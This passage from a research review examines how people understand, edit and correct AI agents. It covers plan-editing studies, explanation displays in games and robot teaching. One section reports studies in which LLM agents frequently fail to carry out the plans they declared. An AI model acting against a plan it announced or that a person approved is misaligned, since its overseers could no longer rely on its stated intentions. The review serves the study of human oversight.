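It then chooses a limited number of concepts so that states with the same description have similar Q-values. If ε is the largest gap in Q-values between any two such states, the policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in expected return. This bound is loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound already reaches 100 when ε is 0.005. The formula is more useful for ranking sets of concepts than for predicting performance.

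In tests on standard games and healthcare data, the automatic choices matched or outperformed lists drawn up by hand. They also made it more effective to correct a wrong concept while the agent was running. The theory assumes that a correction makes the concept more accurate. It does not address how often a busy supervisor would notice that the robot had missed a person.

A concept must also influence the action for correcting it to help. *Prism* (2026) tested this on an agent that plays the board game Go. In each of 500 positions, the experimenters replaced the agent's concept with five alternatives, one at a time, and the chosen move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 trials. So the concepts affect the moves, although a changed move may not be the one a person wanted.

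In a second test, the program played random legal moves whenever a particular concept was active. One concept was active in 15.4 per cent of positions, and disabling it in this way cut the win rate against a standard Go program from 100 to 51.8 per cent. Disabling any one of sixty others changed the win rate by less than 5 percentage points. A person choosing what to edit would do well to start by ranking the concepts by their effect on the win rate, since most of them hardly affect it.

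There is little evidence on how well real users manage to edit the policies or plans that agents show them. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that used concept bottlenecks, argues that these models come with "grand promises" of interpretability that researchers rarely test on people.

A policy can also be a short program that a person edits as text. A program can store what the agent was doing, which Paleja's trees cannot. For example, the line "once you have set off for an onion, fetch it unless the pots fill up" would make a cooking agent's announcements more reliable. But a program with memory is harder to check than a tree, because the agent can act differently in the same kitchen depending on what happened earlier.

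### Editing a plan before the agent acts

Most people would rather edit a list of steps than a tree or a program. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an assistant that wrote such lists. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Half the plans had a flaw.

Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could supervise the execution by approving each action, commenting on it or replacing it with their own. One group could do both and another could do neither. The table compares people who could do neither with people who could only edit the plan. Experts rated the plans from 1 to 5.

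| Task | Original plan | Plan quality, unedited → edited | Success, unedited → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 2.0 → 2.3 | 0% → 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% → 66% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 3.0 → 2.7 | 44% → 36% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 5.0 → 4.3 | 95% → 75% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 5.0 → 4.6 | 98% → 92% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 5.0 → 4.7 | 6% → 3% |

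Across all four groups, editing significantly improved the plan for the currency trades and significantly worsened four other plans. Part of this pattern comes from the rating scale, because a plan that starts with the top rating cannot be rated any higher after editing. But in the alarm task the success rate also fell significantly, so the harm there was real.

In the currency task, the flaw in the plan was hard to spot. The assistant turned each main step into only one action, and its plan put both trades in the same step, so it carried out only one of them. A tutorial had explained this rule, and the interface had a "split step" button for dividing such steps. Even so, about nine in ten of the people who could edit the plan failed to get both trades done. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

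Whether plan editing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often plans are flawed. In the only two tasks where success changed significantly, editing raised it by 10 points when the plan was flawed and lowered it by 20 when the plan was sound. At those rates, editing would help overall only if more than two-thirds of plans were flawed. Among people who could also supervise the execution, the gain was 13 points and the loss was 7, which lowers the threshold to about a third. Two tasks are too few to establish the real figures, but routine editing should become less worthwhile as models improve and write fewer flawed plans.

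### Trust in plausible plans

He and colleagues expected that editing a plan would make people judge it more critically. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result, and counted the answer as well calibrated if someone trusted a plan with the top rating or distrusted any other. Editing did not improve calibration. On average, about 50 per cent of answers were well calibrated in every group, which is also what someone would score by trusting all six original plans. Trust in a plan had almost no correlation with its quality (0.06).

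This measure is somewhat harsh. The plan for the credit card payment was rated 3, so trusting it counted as a mistake, yet the assistant completed that task without help 78 per cent of the time. The currency plan is a clearer case because it never worked without editing, and at most 27 per cent of any group gave a well-calibrated answer about it.

A sound plan did not guarantee success either. The plan for the trip to Japan had the top rating, but while carrying it out the assistant usually chose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. Supervising the execution raised the success rate for this task from 6 to 23 per cent, and this was the only task in which supervision made a significant difference. Of the 717 cases with a top-rated plan, 235 failed, nearly always because the assistant filled in a detail wrongly or produced no valid action. Editing the plan can't prevent such errors,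 because they arise after the plan is finished.

People who could edit plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and they felt less confident about the plans. The researchers recommend adjusting people's involvement to suit the task. One participant proposed a cycle of planning, testing, observing and planning again. The study didn't allow this because participants couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun.

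### Newer tools for planning together

Later systems let people alternate between planning and acting. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a shared document for scientific research, where a person and an agent can both revise the steps and carry them out. A user who learns something from the second step can rewrite the fourth before the agent reaches it.

Another approach is to let people change the goals and leave the steps to a planning program. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes such a system and a study in which 131 people used it to plan a parent's afternoon. Participants chose which goals to include, and one group could also ask about the plan in their own words. Users can't spoil a plan by deleting a necessary step, but they also can't tell the program to do things in a particular way.

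*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a system for editing plans that several agents carry out together. It has the richest set of editing tools. AMBIPOM draws the plan as a diagram of boxes and arrows, and users can edit a box by hand, comment on the whole plan or a selected part, or have a language model merge or split steps. In a study at an industry research lab, 13 people each repaired eight plans, half with AMBIPOM and half with a simpler version that allowed only hand edits and comments on the whole plan.

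Plan quality was slightly higher with the basic tools than with the extra ones. However, commenting on a selected part saved some back-and-forth, and automatic merging and splitting took less mental effort than doing it by hand. Participants compared commenting on the whole plan to "rolling a dice", because the model might rewrite steps they had been happy with. They usually described broad changes in words and then fixed the details by hand. In 169 of their 178 written comments, they told the system what to do, and in the other nine they described what was wrong.

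As sessions went on, participants trusted the model's help more and checked its results less. They were experienced users of language models who began with fairly low trust in them, and a session could last nearly three hours. For long tasks, it may be better to ask people for a few checks where a mistake would do the most harm than to offer them constant control.

The same team tested how well language models make the changes people ask for. They damaged 200 good plans in various ways to create 1,150 repair tasks, each with a written instruction. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left at least 97 per cent of the unrelated steps unchanged, and on a set of arithmetic problems the repaired plans gave the right answer 84 per cent of the time. When it saw and rewrote only the selected part, all the unrelated steps stayed the same, but success on the arithmetic problems was 55 per cent.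 Showing the model the rest of the plan as well raised this to 66 per cent. A part rewritten separately may no longer fit with the other steps, as when a new step produces a number that no later step uses.

### Does the agent follow the plan?

Editing an agent's plan helps only if the agent then follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether three language models followed their own plans on four sets of tasks, including simulated household jobs and software repair. Each agent wrote a plan and could see it while choosing its actions one at a time. They counted a run as following the plan if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between.

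On three of the four sets, agents followed their plans in only 12 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model. On the fourth, which involved using websites, they followed them in 42 to 68 per cent. In the household simulator, agents followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven.

These figures are approximate, because the program that compared plans with actions agreed only modestly with human judges. The judges agreed with each other no better, which suggests that it is often unclear whether an agent has followed a plan. Departing from a plan can also be sensible, for instance if the cup isn't in the cupboard where the agent expected it. But a person who has corrected the sixth step can't count on the agent to carry it out.

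A designer can prevent this by having ordinary software pass the steps to the agent in order. Oota's team built several versions of this arrangement. The table shows how often one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded in the household simulator.

| Use of the plan | Success |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44% |
| Plan supplied as background | 48% |
| Fixed plan, one step after another | 56% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63% |
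| Plan divided into subgoals | 84% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 92% |

The fixed plan comes closest to carrying out exactly what a person has approved, but it added only eight points. The most successful method tries several plans, which gives it more chances to succeed, but a person would have to read all of them. Plans with subgoals did nearly as well, and a person could edit them beforehand. However, they averaged 13 steps, and the agent finished every step before reaching its limit in only 37 per cent of tasks.

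The agents wrote all these plans themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how they treat a step that a person has changed. A designer could let the agent adapt the steps it wrote but require it to ask before skipping or replacing one that the person had edited. Someone who corrected two of 13 steps would then be asked only when one of those two no longer worked.

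## Do explanations improve understanding and teamwork?

An agent that stops to ask about an edited step needs a person who understands the agent well enough to answer. In experiments, explanations have often improved people's understanding of an agent. They have less often helped the team score more or finish sooner, and in one experiment they made skilled players slower.

### What researchers measure

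| Measure | How researchers take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | People guess the agent's next action | Whether they guessed for the right reason |
| Situation awareness | The game pauses and people answer questions about it | Whether they would use the knowledge while playing |
| Team performance | Points scored or time taken | Why the team did well or badly |
| Workload | People rate how demanding the task was, usually on a questionnaire called NASA-TLX | Distraction that people didn't notice |
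| Trust and fluency | People rate the agent, and how smoothly they worked with it | Whether the agent deserves the rating |

Asking people to predict an agent's decisions is the most direct test of their mental model, but it doesn't test whether their reasons for those predictions are right. Someone who believed that the warehouse robot stopped for people, when it actually stopped for glare, would still have predicted nearly all of its decisions.

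*Situation awareness* has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Researchers usually measure it by pausing the task, hiding the screen and asking questions. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), people searched for targets alongside an agent, and each round paused three times for questions such as where the two players were and how much health they had left. A person could answer these perfectly without knowing how the agent chooses its actions, so the researchers also quizzed people on what it would do in three scenarios. A three-question quiz has only four possible scores, so it can detect only fairly large differences in understanding.

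Team performance shows whether an explanation was useful in a particular task, but the result depends on the scoring rules. In the same game, a team gained 10 points for identifying a target and lost 400 if the human player was destroyed. One such loss cancels out the points from 40 targets, so a few unlucky rounds could hide a real improvement in searching.

### Watching a tank choose its targets

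In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested how well people understood an agent, but not how well they worked with it. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent controls a tank and has to attack an object in one of four quadrants. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging its own side.

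The agent learned a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one. It chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where Q_c is the expected return from rewards of type c. *Reward bars* show these parts side by side. Suppose the agent expects 150 points from attacking a large fort but also a loss of 40 from harm to its own side, and 120 from a small fort with a loss of 5. The totals are 110 and 115, so it attacks the small fort. The totals alone show a slight preference, while the bars show that the agent is giving up points to protect its own side.

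Each participant saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. The maps showed how much each part of the expected reward would change if an object had, for example, a different size or less health. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation their group received, so they had to apply earlier explanations to a new situation.

At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four facts, including that the agent maximises its score and prefers to attack enemies. People who had seen both kinds of explanation did significantly better than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). People who had seen only one kind did not do significantly better than those who had seen neither.

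The reward bars also revealed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and it still predicted that it would lose points from such attacks even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight of the about 60 people who saw the bars described this fault, and nobody without the bars did.

Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and at three of them the people with both explanations did worst and the people with none did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. Another, who had seen both kinds of explanation, tried to weigh several factors and chose the wrong target. The bars did help people predict that the agent would ignore enemy tanks if it could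 attack something else. None of the agent's six types of reward concerned tanks.

The explanations also took effort to read. Participants who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, while someone sharing a kitchen with an agent would have seconds. Even so, those who saw both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the experiment.

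Better-organised explanations may avoid some of this overload. Boggess and colleagues tested their explanations of robot teams on two groups of about 20 people. With a summary that listed which robots do which tasks and in what order, people answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for an older type of summary, and took about as long. The explanations that answered "when", "why not" and "what next" questions also helped people predict what the robots would do. Both comparisons were with another explanation, so they don't measure how much people would have understood without one, and nobody in these studies had to work with the robots.

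### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested understanding and teamwork separately, because pausing a game to ask questions could disrupt the teamwork. A person and a robot built an 89-piece house in *Minecraft*, where players gather materials and build with blocks. The robot gathered wood and stone, made tools and left what it could spare in a shared chest, but only the person could build.

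The robot uses two small decision trees with four end points each. One infers what the person is doing, and the other uses that inference to choose the robot's next job. The researchers wrote both trees by hand and tuned them with 30 pilot participants until the robot cooperated well. The explanations were therefore short and completely faithful, which would be hard to achieve with a learned policy.

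The researchers compared three displays: one with no explanation, one with a status message such as "Chop Birch Wood", and one showing the decision trees with the active branch highlighted. In the test of understanding, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and answered nine questions every two minutes.

| Level of awareness | Example of a question | Status message | Decision tree |
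|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Understanding | Does the robot take into account whether the human is mining? | Better, p < 0.05 | Better, p < 0.001 |
| Predicting | What will the robot do next if the human carries on as now? | No significant gain | Better, p < 0.05 |

The table compares each display with no explanation. The pattern makes sense because a status message shows what the robot is doing now, while a tree also shows when it would do something else. But some questions were about facts that the tree had just displayed, such as what information the robot uses, so part of the gain shows only that people could read and remember the tree. They could also study it freely because they weren't playing.

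In the test of teamwork, 30 people built the house alone and then three times with a robot, using a different display each time. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the policy was always the same. The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the players into 17 faster "experts" and 13 slower "novices". Everyone had played *Minecraft* for at least 20 hours, so even the novices were not beginners.

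Novices finished sooner with status messages than with trees or no explanation, and trees gave them no advantage over no explanation. Experts took longer when they had an explanation. They also did worse when the display showed both the robot's choice of job and its inference about what they were doing.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate such a cooperative robot, so the display distracted them and helped them little. This is plausible, but scores on the workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the displays. Either people didn't notice the distraction or something else slowed them down.

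The split between novices and experts also calls for caution, because the researchers made it after seeing the data. The solo builds came first, so the explanations can't have affected them. But the researchers could have divided the 30 people in several ways, which gave them more chances to find a pattern, and each group was small. Confirming the reversal would take another study that sets the boundary in advance.

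Novices and experts had similar opinions of the robot, even though the explanations affected their speed differently. With trees, players rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate, and felt closer to it, than with no explanation. Trust rose only among those who saw the robot's choice of job without its inference about them. Ratings of likability and of how fluently the team worked did not change significantly. The study used about ten rating scales, and only the result for closeness would have remained significant if the researchers had lowered the significance threshold to account for that many tests.

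Trees therefore improved people's opinion of the robot without making either group faster, so anyone who relied on the ratings would have chosen trees and saved no time. In the later kitchen study by Paleja's team, looking at a tree didn't measurably raise scores either.

### Showing where the agent will go next

The arrows that show a cooking agent's next moves have produced better results. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, a separate network generates them by predicting the agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of an Overcooked-AI game. The network learned from recordings of the agent playing with other programs and doesn't need access to the agent's policy, so it works with agents that can't generate their own explanations.

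The researchers divided 87 people into three groups, which saw real predictions, random ones or none. Everyone played ten 80-second games, in five kitchens with two different agents. Real predictions significantly raised scores with both agents in four of the five kitchens. Random predictions didn't, so the improvement didn't come just from having arrows on the screen.

In the fifth kitchen, one player can fill the pots while the other serves, and their paths hardly cross. The researchers concluded that most pairs found this arrangement without help, so the predictions had nothing to improve. But everyone played this kitchen last, after eight other games, so practice may also have made the arrows less useful.

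The predictor correctly predicted about 60 to 87 per cent of the agent's actions when the agent played with people. At 60 per cent, all three predictions would be right only about 22 per cent of the time if the errors were independent. Scores still rose in the kitchen where accuracy was lowest. A rough idea of the agent's direction may be enough for players to get out of its way, and a wrong arrow lasts only until the next prediction. The game ran at five steps a second, so three actions cover 0.6 seconds.

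Players who saw real predictions rated their ability to predict the agent more highly, but nobody tested whether they could. They scored more than players without predictions but did not rate the teamwork as significantly more efficient. In *Minecraft*, by contrast, the trees improved people's ratings but not their speed.

The statistics probably overstate how certain the gains are. The overall tests treat the 430 games with each agent as independent, although each person played five of them. A skilled player is likely to score well in all five, so the games provide less evidence than 430 independent games would. The comparison with random arrows is still a strength that most studies of explanations lack.

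### An agent that speaks

Fernandes and Sardinha tested their status messages with a learned policy instead of a hand-written one. They randomly assigned 38 people to a cooking agent that stayed silent, displayed its messages or spoke them. Each person played four 80-second games in the same kitchen.

| Group | Players | Score | Improvement per game | Felt bond with the agent (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
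| No messages | 14 | 125 | 4.6 | 4.65 |
| Text | 14 | 113 | 8.0 | 4.26 |
| Speech | 10 | 116 | 11.2 | 3.23 |

Players who received messages scored 114 on average, 11 points (about half a soup) less than players who received none. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 4, so messages are unlikely to bring a large benefit in this kitchen, but they could do harm.

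The players with messages seemed to learn faster, improving by 9.3 points a game compared with 4.6, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.087). It may also reflect a slow start. If the scores in the table are averages over the four games, these rates imply that players with messages began about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind. The messages might have helped players learn how the agent behaves, or distracted them until they learned to ignore the messages. Longer experiments could distinguish these possibilities, because players with messages would eventually outscore those without only if the messages were useful.

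Players who heard the agent felt a weaker bond with it than players in either of the other groups. Fernandes and Sardinha tested 13 ratings, so they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.0038, and only the difference in bond met it (p = 0.003). Text had no measurable effect on the bond.

They suggest that people treat a speaking agent as a partner and take its words as promises. This agent often breaks them by changing subtask partway through. One player whose agent was silent, and so made no promises, wrote that they "became friends". Speech is also much harder to miss than text. Several players in the text group didn't notice the messages until later games because they were watching the middle of the screen. One player who heard the messages had expected to become more synchronised with the agent, but felt that it blocked them more in each game.

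This account fits the way the agent works, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Only ten people heard the agent, and the voice came from their own web browsers, so its quality varied. A poor voice, or frequent requests to get past, could also have weakened the bond. A direct test would use the same voice for two agents, one that finishes what it announces and one that often doesn't. If broken promises are the problem, only the second agent should lose people's goodwill.

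The result also differs between versions of the study. In the shorter version, a conference abstract, Fernandes and Sardinha report no significant effect on any rating of the agent or the teamwork. The difference in learning is also weaker there (p = 0.158). Another study should therefore confirm the weaker bond before anyone decides that agents should not give explanations.

### Why the results differ

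One reason is that some people have less left to learn about the agent. A perfect explanation can correct only one in ten predictions for a player who already predicts nine in ten of the agent's actions, but five in ten for a player who predicts half. This may be why status messages helped slower *Minecraft* players and not faster ones. It may also apply to the speaking agent, since its players rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average.

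However, people can be good at a game without understanding the agent. In Anderson's study, 97 of the 124 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours, and explanations still improved their descriptions of how the agent worked. An expert builder may know little about a new robot, especially one less predictable than the robot in *Minecraft*. Testing how well people can predict the agent at the start of a study would be better than asking how much they play.

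Time pressure also matters. The people in Anderson's study had minutes to examine each decision, and those who answered questions about the *Minecraft* robot had nothing else to do. The speaking agent's kitchen ran twice as fast as the kitchens with arrows. People had to look away from the cooks to read a message at the bottom of the screen, whereas the arrows appeared on the floor where the agent was about to walk.

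An explanation can also come before or after the work. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) used this approach with 66 people, who helped two driverless ground vehicles when the vehicles ran into difficulty. Participants completed one task, reviewed it with an experimenter, and then did a second task. Each task paused five times for questions about the vehicles. The review gives people time to learn, and the second task checks whether they can use the knowledge under pressure. Reviewing a task isn't enough when someone needs to know what an agent is about to do, but it suits general facts, such as which obstacles the agent can't handle.

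People may also need fewer messages as they get used to an agent. Fernandes and Sardinha cite a 2023 study in which a person secretly played the AI teammate. Participants liked a teammate that volunteered information, but too much distracted them, particularly once the team had settled into a routine. An agent could therefore say more in the first few games and later speak only when it departs from its usual behaviour.

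The explanations also contained different information. Arrows help a player step aside, and a status message helps them choose a different job, as long as the agent finishes the one it announced. Trees and reward bars can reveal why an agent makes a bad choice, but they take the longest to read. Players may never use that deeper understanding in a short game with a cooperative agent, so the simplest display can work best even if it teaches them the least.

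Small samples make all of these comparisons uncertain. Fernandes and Sardinha calculated that their study could reliably detect only large effects, meaning a difference of about 18 points, or nearly the value of one soup, between players with and without messages. The *Minecraft* study timed each player with all three displays, which reduces the influence of differences between people, but its main conclusions rest on groups of 13 and 17. The reasons given here for the differences are therefore hypotheses. To test them, researchers would have to vary one factor at a time, for example by giving the same messages at two game speeds.

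### Players could not tell the agent to change

Neither the *Minecraft* robot nor the speaking agent could take advice. *Minecraft* players couldn't send the robot messages. They could influence it only by changing their own actions, because it chose its job based on what it inferred they were doing. One of the awareness questions asked what a player should do to get the robot to chop wood. Players with the speaking agent could respond only by moving around the kitchen. One wrote that the agent cooperated by announcing its next action, but that real coordination was impossible because "I couldn't tell it to act differently". Another wanted the agent to notice players' mistakes and suggest how to fix them.

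Under these conditions, an explanation can improve the score only if it helps people adapt to the agent. A player who learns that the agent ignores onions on the counter can stop leaving them there, but can't teach it to pick them up. So these experiments can't measure how useful that understanding would be to someone who could correct the agent.

The ability to give advice could also affect whether an explanation is worth the time it takes to read. Suppose an expert spends 30 seconds reading a tree and learns that the robot always takes a long way round. That time may be wasted if the expert can't tell the robot to take another route. But if they can, and the new route saves 5 seconds a trip, the time saved equals the time spent reading after six trips.

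## Do explanations improve the advice people give?

An explanation could help an expert give the robot better instructions, make no difference, or lead the expert to correct the wrong thing. Few experiments have tested which of these happens. Most studies of explanations give people no way to change the agent, and most studies of advice, including the human test of EXPAND, show people only the agent's behaviour.

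### The experiment the question needs

Take the warehouse robot that stops for glare and ignores people. In a direct test, every participant would watch this robot and write rules for it in the same format. Half of them, chosen at random, would also see an explanation. The researchers would then retrain a separate copy of the robot on each person's advice and test it in aisles that nobody had seen. The benefit of the explanation is

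B = mean J(π_E) − mean J(π_N)

where J(π) measures how well a policy does what people wanted in the new aisles. π_E is a policy retrained on advice from someone who saw the explanation, and π_N is one retrained on advice from someone who didn't. All copies start from the same policy, so apart from chance, B reflects only the difference in advice.

Reading an explanation takes time, so the group without explanations should spend that time watching more of the robot's behaviour. A third group could see explanations from a different robot, which would serve the same purpose as the random arrows in Overcooked. Some participants should advise a robot with no fault, because advice can make a sound policy worse, as people's edits did to sound plans.

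The test would also need about 63 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Studies in which each person tries every condition can use fewer people, but several of the studies below had only ten or twelve participants.

### A robot that names what it is unsure about

The closest test so far is *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which compares teaching with and without an explanation and measures what the robot learned. People guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug of coffee, which is demonstration rather than advice in the strict sense.

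The robot had to learn how much four things matter: keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, and keeping away from the laptop and from people. It learns a weight θ_i for each of these features. Demonstrations can be ambiguous, however. If someone's movements pass the laptop at widely varying distances, either the distance doesn't matter to them or they were concentrating on the mug. Merker and colleagues therefore add a number β_i for how much attention the person paid to each feature. The probability of a demonstrated movement τ is then

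P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

where φ_i(τ) measures feature i along the movement, such as its distance from the laptop. If β_i is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about θ_i, because every value of θ_i gives the same probability.

The program looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had attended to them. It then produces a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assumes the person focused on the named feature and gave little attention to the rest. For the original demonstrations, it assumes the reverse.

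Twelve people taught a real robot in three ways. In the *unguided* condition, the robot only requested demonstrations. In the *rollout* condition, it first performed the task as learned so far. In the *explanation* condition, it named the neglected feature. Everyone knew all four goals in advance, and the explanation always named the right feature. The researchers combined each person's demonstrations with the same flawed starting set, retrained the robot, and scored the movements it would choose.

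| Condition | Change in score | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only explanations improved the score, by a small but significant margin over each of the other two conditions. Workload and preference did not differ significantly.

However, the learning program used the special attention weights only in the explanation condition, where it had directed people's attention itself. Without those weights, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant, although the trend still favoured explanations.

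The explanation therefore seems to have helped mainly by making the demonstrations easier for the robot to interpret. Once a robot has asked about the laptop, it can assume that the next demonstration is about the laptop, which it couldn't safely do without asking. This is an advantage, but the usual claim is that people who understand an agent better will teach it better.

The demonstrations did change somewhat. After an explanation, people mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and their movements varied more on the other features. After a rollout, they often concentrated on the wrong feature, so watching the robot's behaviour was a poor way to find the fault. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement in the demonstrations. Its conditions also favoured explanations, since a real system would sometimes name the wrong feature.

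### Showing uncertainty without words

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal tested a similar idea in *Teachable Robots* (2008). People taught a simulated kitchen robot with rewards and could also direct its attention to objects. Before acting, one version of the robot looked at each object it might use next, so several glances meant it had several options. People who taught this version gave more guidance when the robot was uncertain, and less when it wasn't, than people whose robot didn't look first. The gaze improved the timing of their advice, though not necessarily the quality of each piece.

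Where a robot displays its uncertainty can also matter. In *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), ten people guided a robot arm through chores such as putting a ball in a basket. The robot's training had left out either the beginning or the end of each chore. A number on a screen, an inflatable pad on the table or an inflatable sleeve around the robot arm showed how uncertain the robot was at each moment. People then retaught only the part they thought it hadn't learned.

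With the sleeve, people spent less time on this second demonstration, and retraining reduced the robot's uncertainty more than it did with either alternative. But they were not significantly better at finding the right part with the sleeve than with the screen. The researchers suggest that people kept pausing to look at the screen, which made their demonstrations jerky. If so, a display can make demonstrations worse even when people understand it. Every condition gave people information about uncertainty, so we can't tell whether the information itself helped. Lower uncertainty also doesn't guarantee better behaviour, because retraining a robot can reduce its uncertainty about a bad movement.

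### Questions that reveal what a robot has learned

A robot can also show what it has learned through the questions it asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, studied a robot that shows a person two movements and asks which one they prefer. Suppose the robot has learned to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The robot would learn a lot about height from the answer, but the person may conclude that it still hasn't learned to stack.

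Their method chooses questions that both gather information and show what the robot has learned. Here, both movements would stack the dishes correctly and differ only in height. The researchers compared this method with a robot that chose questions only to gather as much information as possible.

In the first study, ten people answered eight questions per task from each robot. They found the revealing questions easier and said these showed more of what the robot had learned. But they rated the two robots' final behaviour about equally, so the revealing questions did not measurably improve what the robot learned.

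A second study, with ten other people, found a more practical benefit. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who answered revealing questions recognised that the cup was the problem, but with the other robot they were unsure about everything, including the preferences it had learned.

In another task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. They typically stopped after about six revealing questions, but went on to the limit of twelve with purely informative ones. Explanations may therefore save teaching effort without improving any single answer. People could only answer the robot's questions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have used what they knew about the cup to give better advice.

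### Explaining a classifier to its teacher

The strongest evidence that explaining and correcting work well together comes from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues asked 77 people to improve a program that sorted messages by topic. Some could only correct the topic of a message. Others also saw which words had led to each decision and could change how much those words counted. The second group understood the program 52 per cent better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

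That group had both an explanation and a more powerful way to give advice, so the study can't separate their effects. The kitchen study tested viewing a tree separately from editing it, and viewing alone brought no measurable gain. In Kulesza's system, the explanation and the controls may depend on each other, since a person can hardly adjust a word's weight without seeing its current weight. The combined result doesn't show that adding an explanation to existing "good" and "bad" buttons would help, though it may be all that matters to a designer.

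*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, a 2021 paper by Bhavya Ghai and colleagues, came closer to isolating the effect of explanations. People labelled examples for a program that was learning to predict whether someone had a high income. Some saw only the example, some also saw the program's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations helped people judge how far to trust the program and prompted richer comments on its reasoning. But they also increased mental workload, and people tended to *anchor* on the program's prediction, shifting their own answers towards it.

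Anchoring is especially harmful in teaching because it affects the examples the program could learn most from. In a hypothetical case, a program gets 30 of 100 examples wrong, and a person working alone would correct 24 of them. If plausible explanations lead the person to drop a quarter of those corrections, only 18 remain. The other six examples then have human labels that repeat the program's mistakes, so testing the program against these labels will overstate its accuracy.

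### Finding the fault

People usually have to find a fault before they can correct it. Kin-Ho Lam and colleagues studied this in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021). Their agent played a strategy game by searching a tree of possible moves and replies, using a learned model to predict the results and a learned function to evaluate them. A small group of AI experts and developers inspected these trees and found several significant flaws of different kinds. For example, a prediction that makes no sense in the game points to a fault in the learned model. However, the study had no comparison group without the trees, and few users have the inspectors' expertise.

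How people inspect an agent also affects whether they find its faults. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), by Roli Khanna and colleagues, tested a structured review adapted from the military practice of discussing a mission afterwards. People who knew the type of game and followed this process were almost six times as likely to find any given bug as those who didn't.

Summaries of an agent's behaviour may help people guess what is wrong, while tools for asking questions may help them check the guess. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people tried to work out what triggered a particular behaviour in an agent. Some watched highlight videos like those of Amir and Amir, while others used a system called ASQ-IT to request clips that matched a description. After two videos, four of five people in the highlights group had guessed the trigger, compared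 with two of eight in the ASQ-IT group. Five ASQ-IT users identified the trigger at some point, and four of them confirmed it with further requests. These results fit the idea that the two methods help at different stages, but the numbers are far too small to rank them.

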